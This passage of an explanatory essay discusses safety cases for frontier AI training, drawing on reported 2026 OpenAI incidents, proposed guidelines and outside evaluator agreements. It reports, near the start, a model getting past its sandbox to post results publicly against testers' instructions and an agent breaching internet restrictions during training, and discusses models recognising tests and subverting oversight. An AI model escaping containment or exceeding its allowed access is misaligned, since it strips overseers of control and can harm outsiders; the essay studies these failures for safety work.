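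A smaller incident shows how an ordinary mistake in setting up a test can have this result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how testers told a model to report its results only inside the company, but the benchmark's public rules included an instruction to post them on a public website. The model followed the public rules and got past the sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so the same set-up had seemed safe. In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and questioned a public chatbot.

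In each case the testers relied on the safety assumption that the sandbox would hold, and a model's behavior proved it false. Stronger elicitation, which gives a model more time, better tools and fewer safeguards, makes this more likely. It makes a failed attempt more convincing evidence of inability, but also makes a successful one more dangerous. Testers also need to know what a model can do to decide how secure the sandbox must be, but that is what the test is supposed to measure. They can assume that the model is more capable than they expect, begin with few tools, and write a small safety case for the test itself. The sandbox has stated limits, so this safety case covers a bounded domain, unlike one for the model's general use.

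Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the July breach, OpenAI paused research work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and assessed each workload before resuming it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommended training frontier models without any live internet access. Removing access protects outsiders, but a closed environment is less like real use, and a model may more easily recognise it as a test.

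OpenAI also turned the failures it had seen in internal use into new tests and safeguards. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Like testing a retrained detector on old counterexamples, this replay provides weak evidence about new kinds of failure.

### A safety case before training

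A safety case written just before release comes too late if training itself can harm people outside the company. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In these runs, a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for its successes. A month earlier, OpenAI had held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment.

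The table summarises the guidelines, drawing on Mowshowitz's outline and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Technical safeguards | Check that training tasks don't reward cheating; measure alignment, including in worst-case stress tests; track whether the model recognises tests, with thresholds that block progress; strengthen containment and monitoring |
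| Operations | Ask staff for dissenting views on how a run could go wrong; get approval from the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist; carry out audits; be able to pause or undo a run; record the remaining risks |
| Incidents | Keep tamper-proof records; find the root cause; publish what happened |

The request for dissenting views comes closest to a search for defeaters. The thresholds for test recognition address that problem directly, but they depend on measuring recognition, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

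A developer that writes a safety case before training also has to make predictions about a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas the case for the car's pedestrian detector covers a finished system. Evidence from earlier models helps only as far as the new one resembles them, so the developer has to check the case repeatedly during training. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

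Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out, but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known problems, and wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. Counting attempts would take little effort and would be useful, because attempts are more common than successes and so give an earlier warning, as near misses do for cars.

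In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will have access to safety case documents and will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

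The fourth, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Outsiders can look for counterexamples to each claim. The second claim depends on elicitation, as an inability argument does.

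How thoroughly the assessors can investigate depends on their access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security and other reasons, and chooses which staff it can interview. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can take them into account.

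OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that this measure is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.
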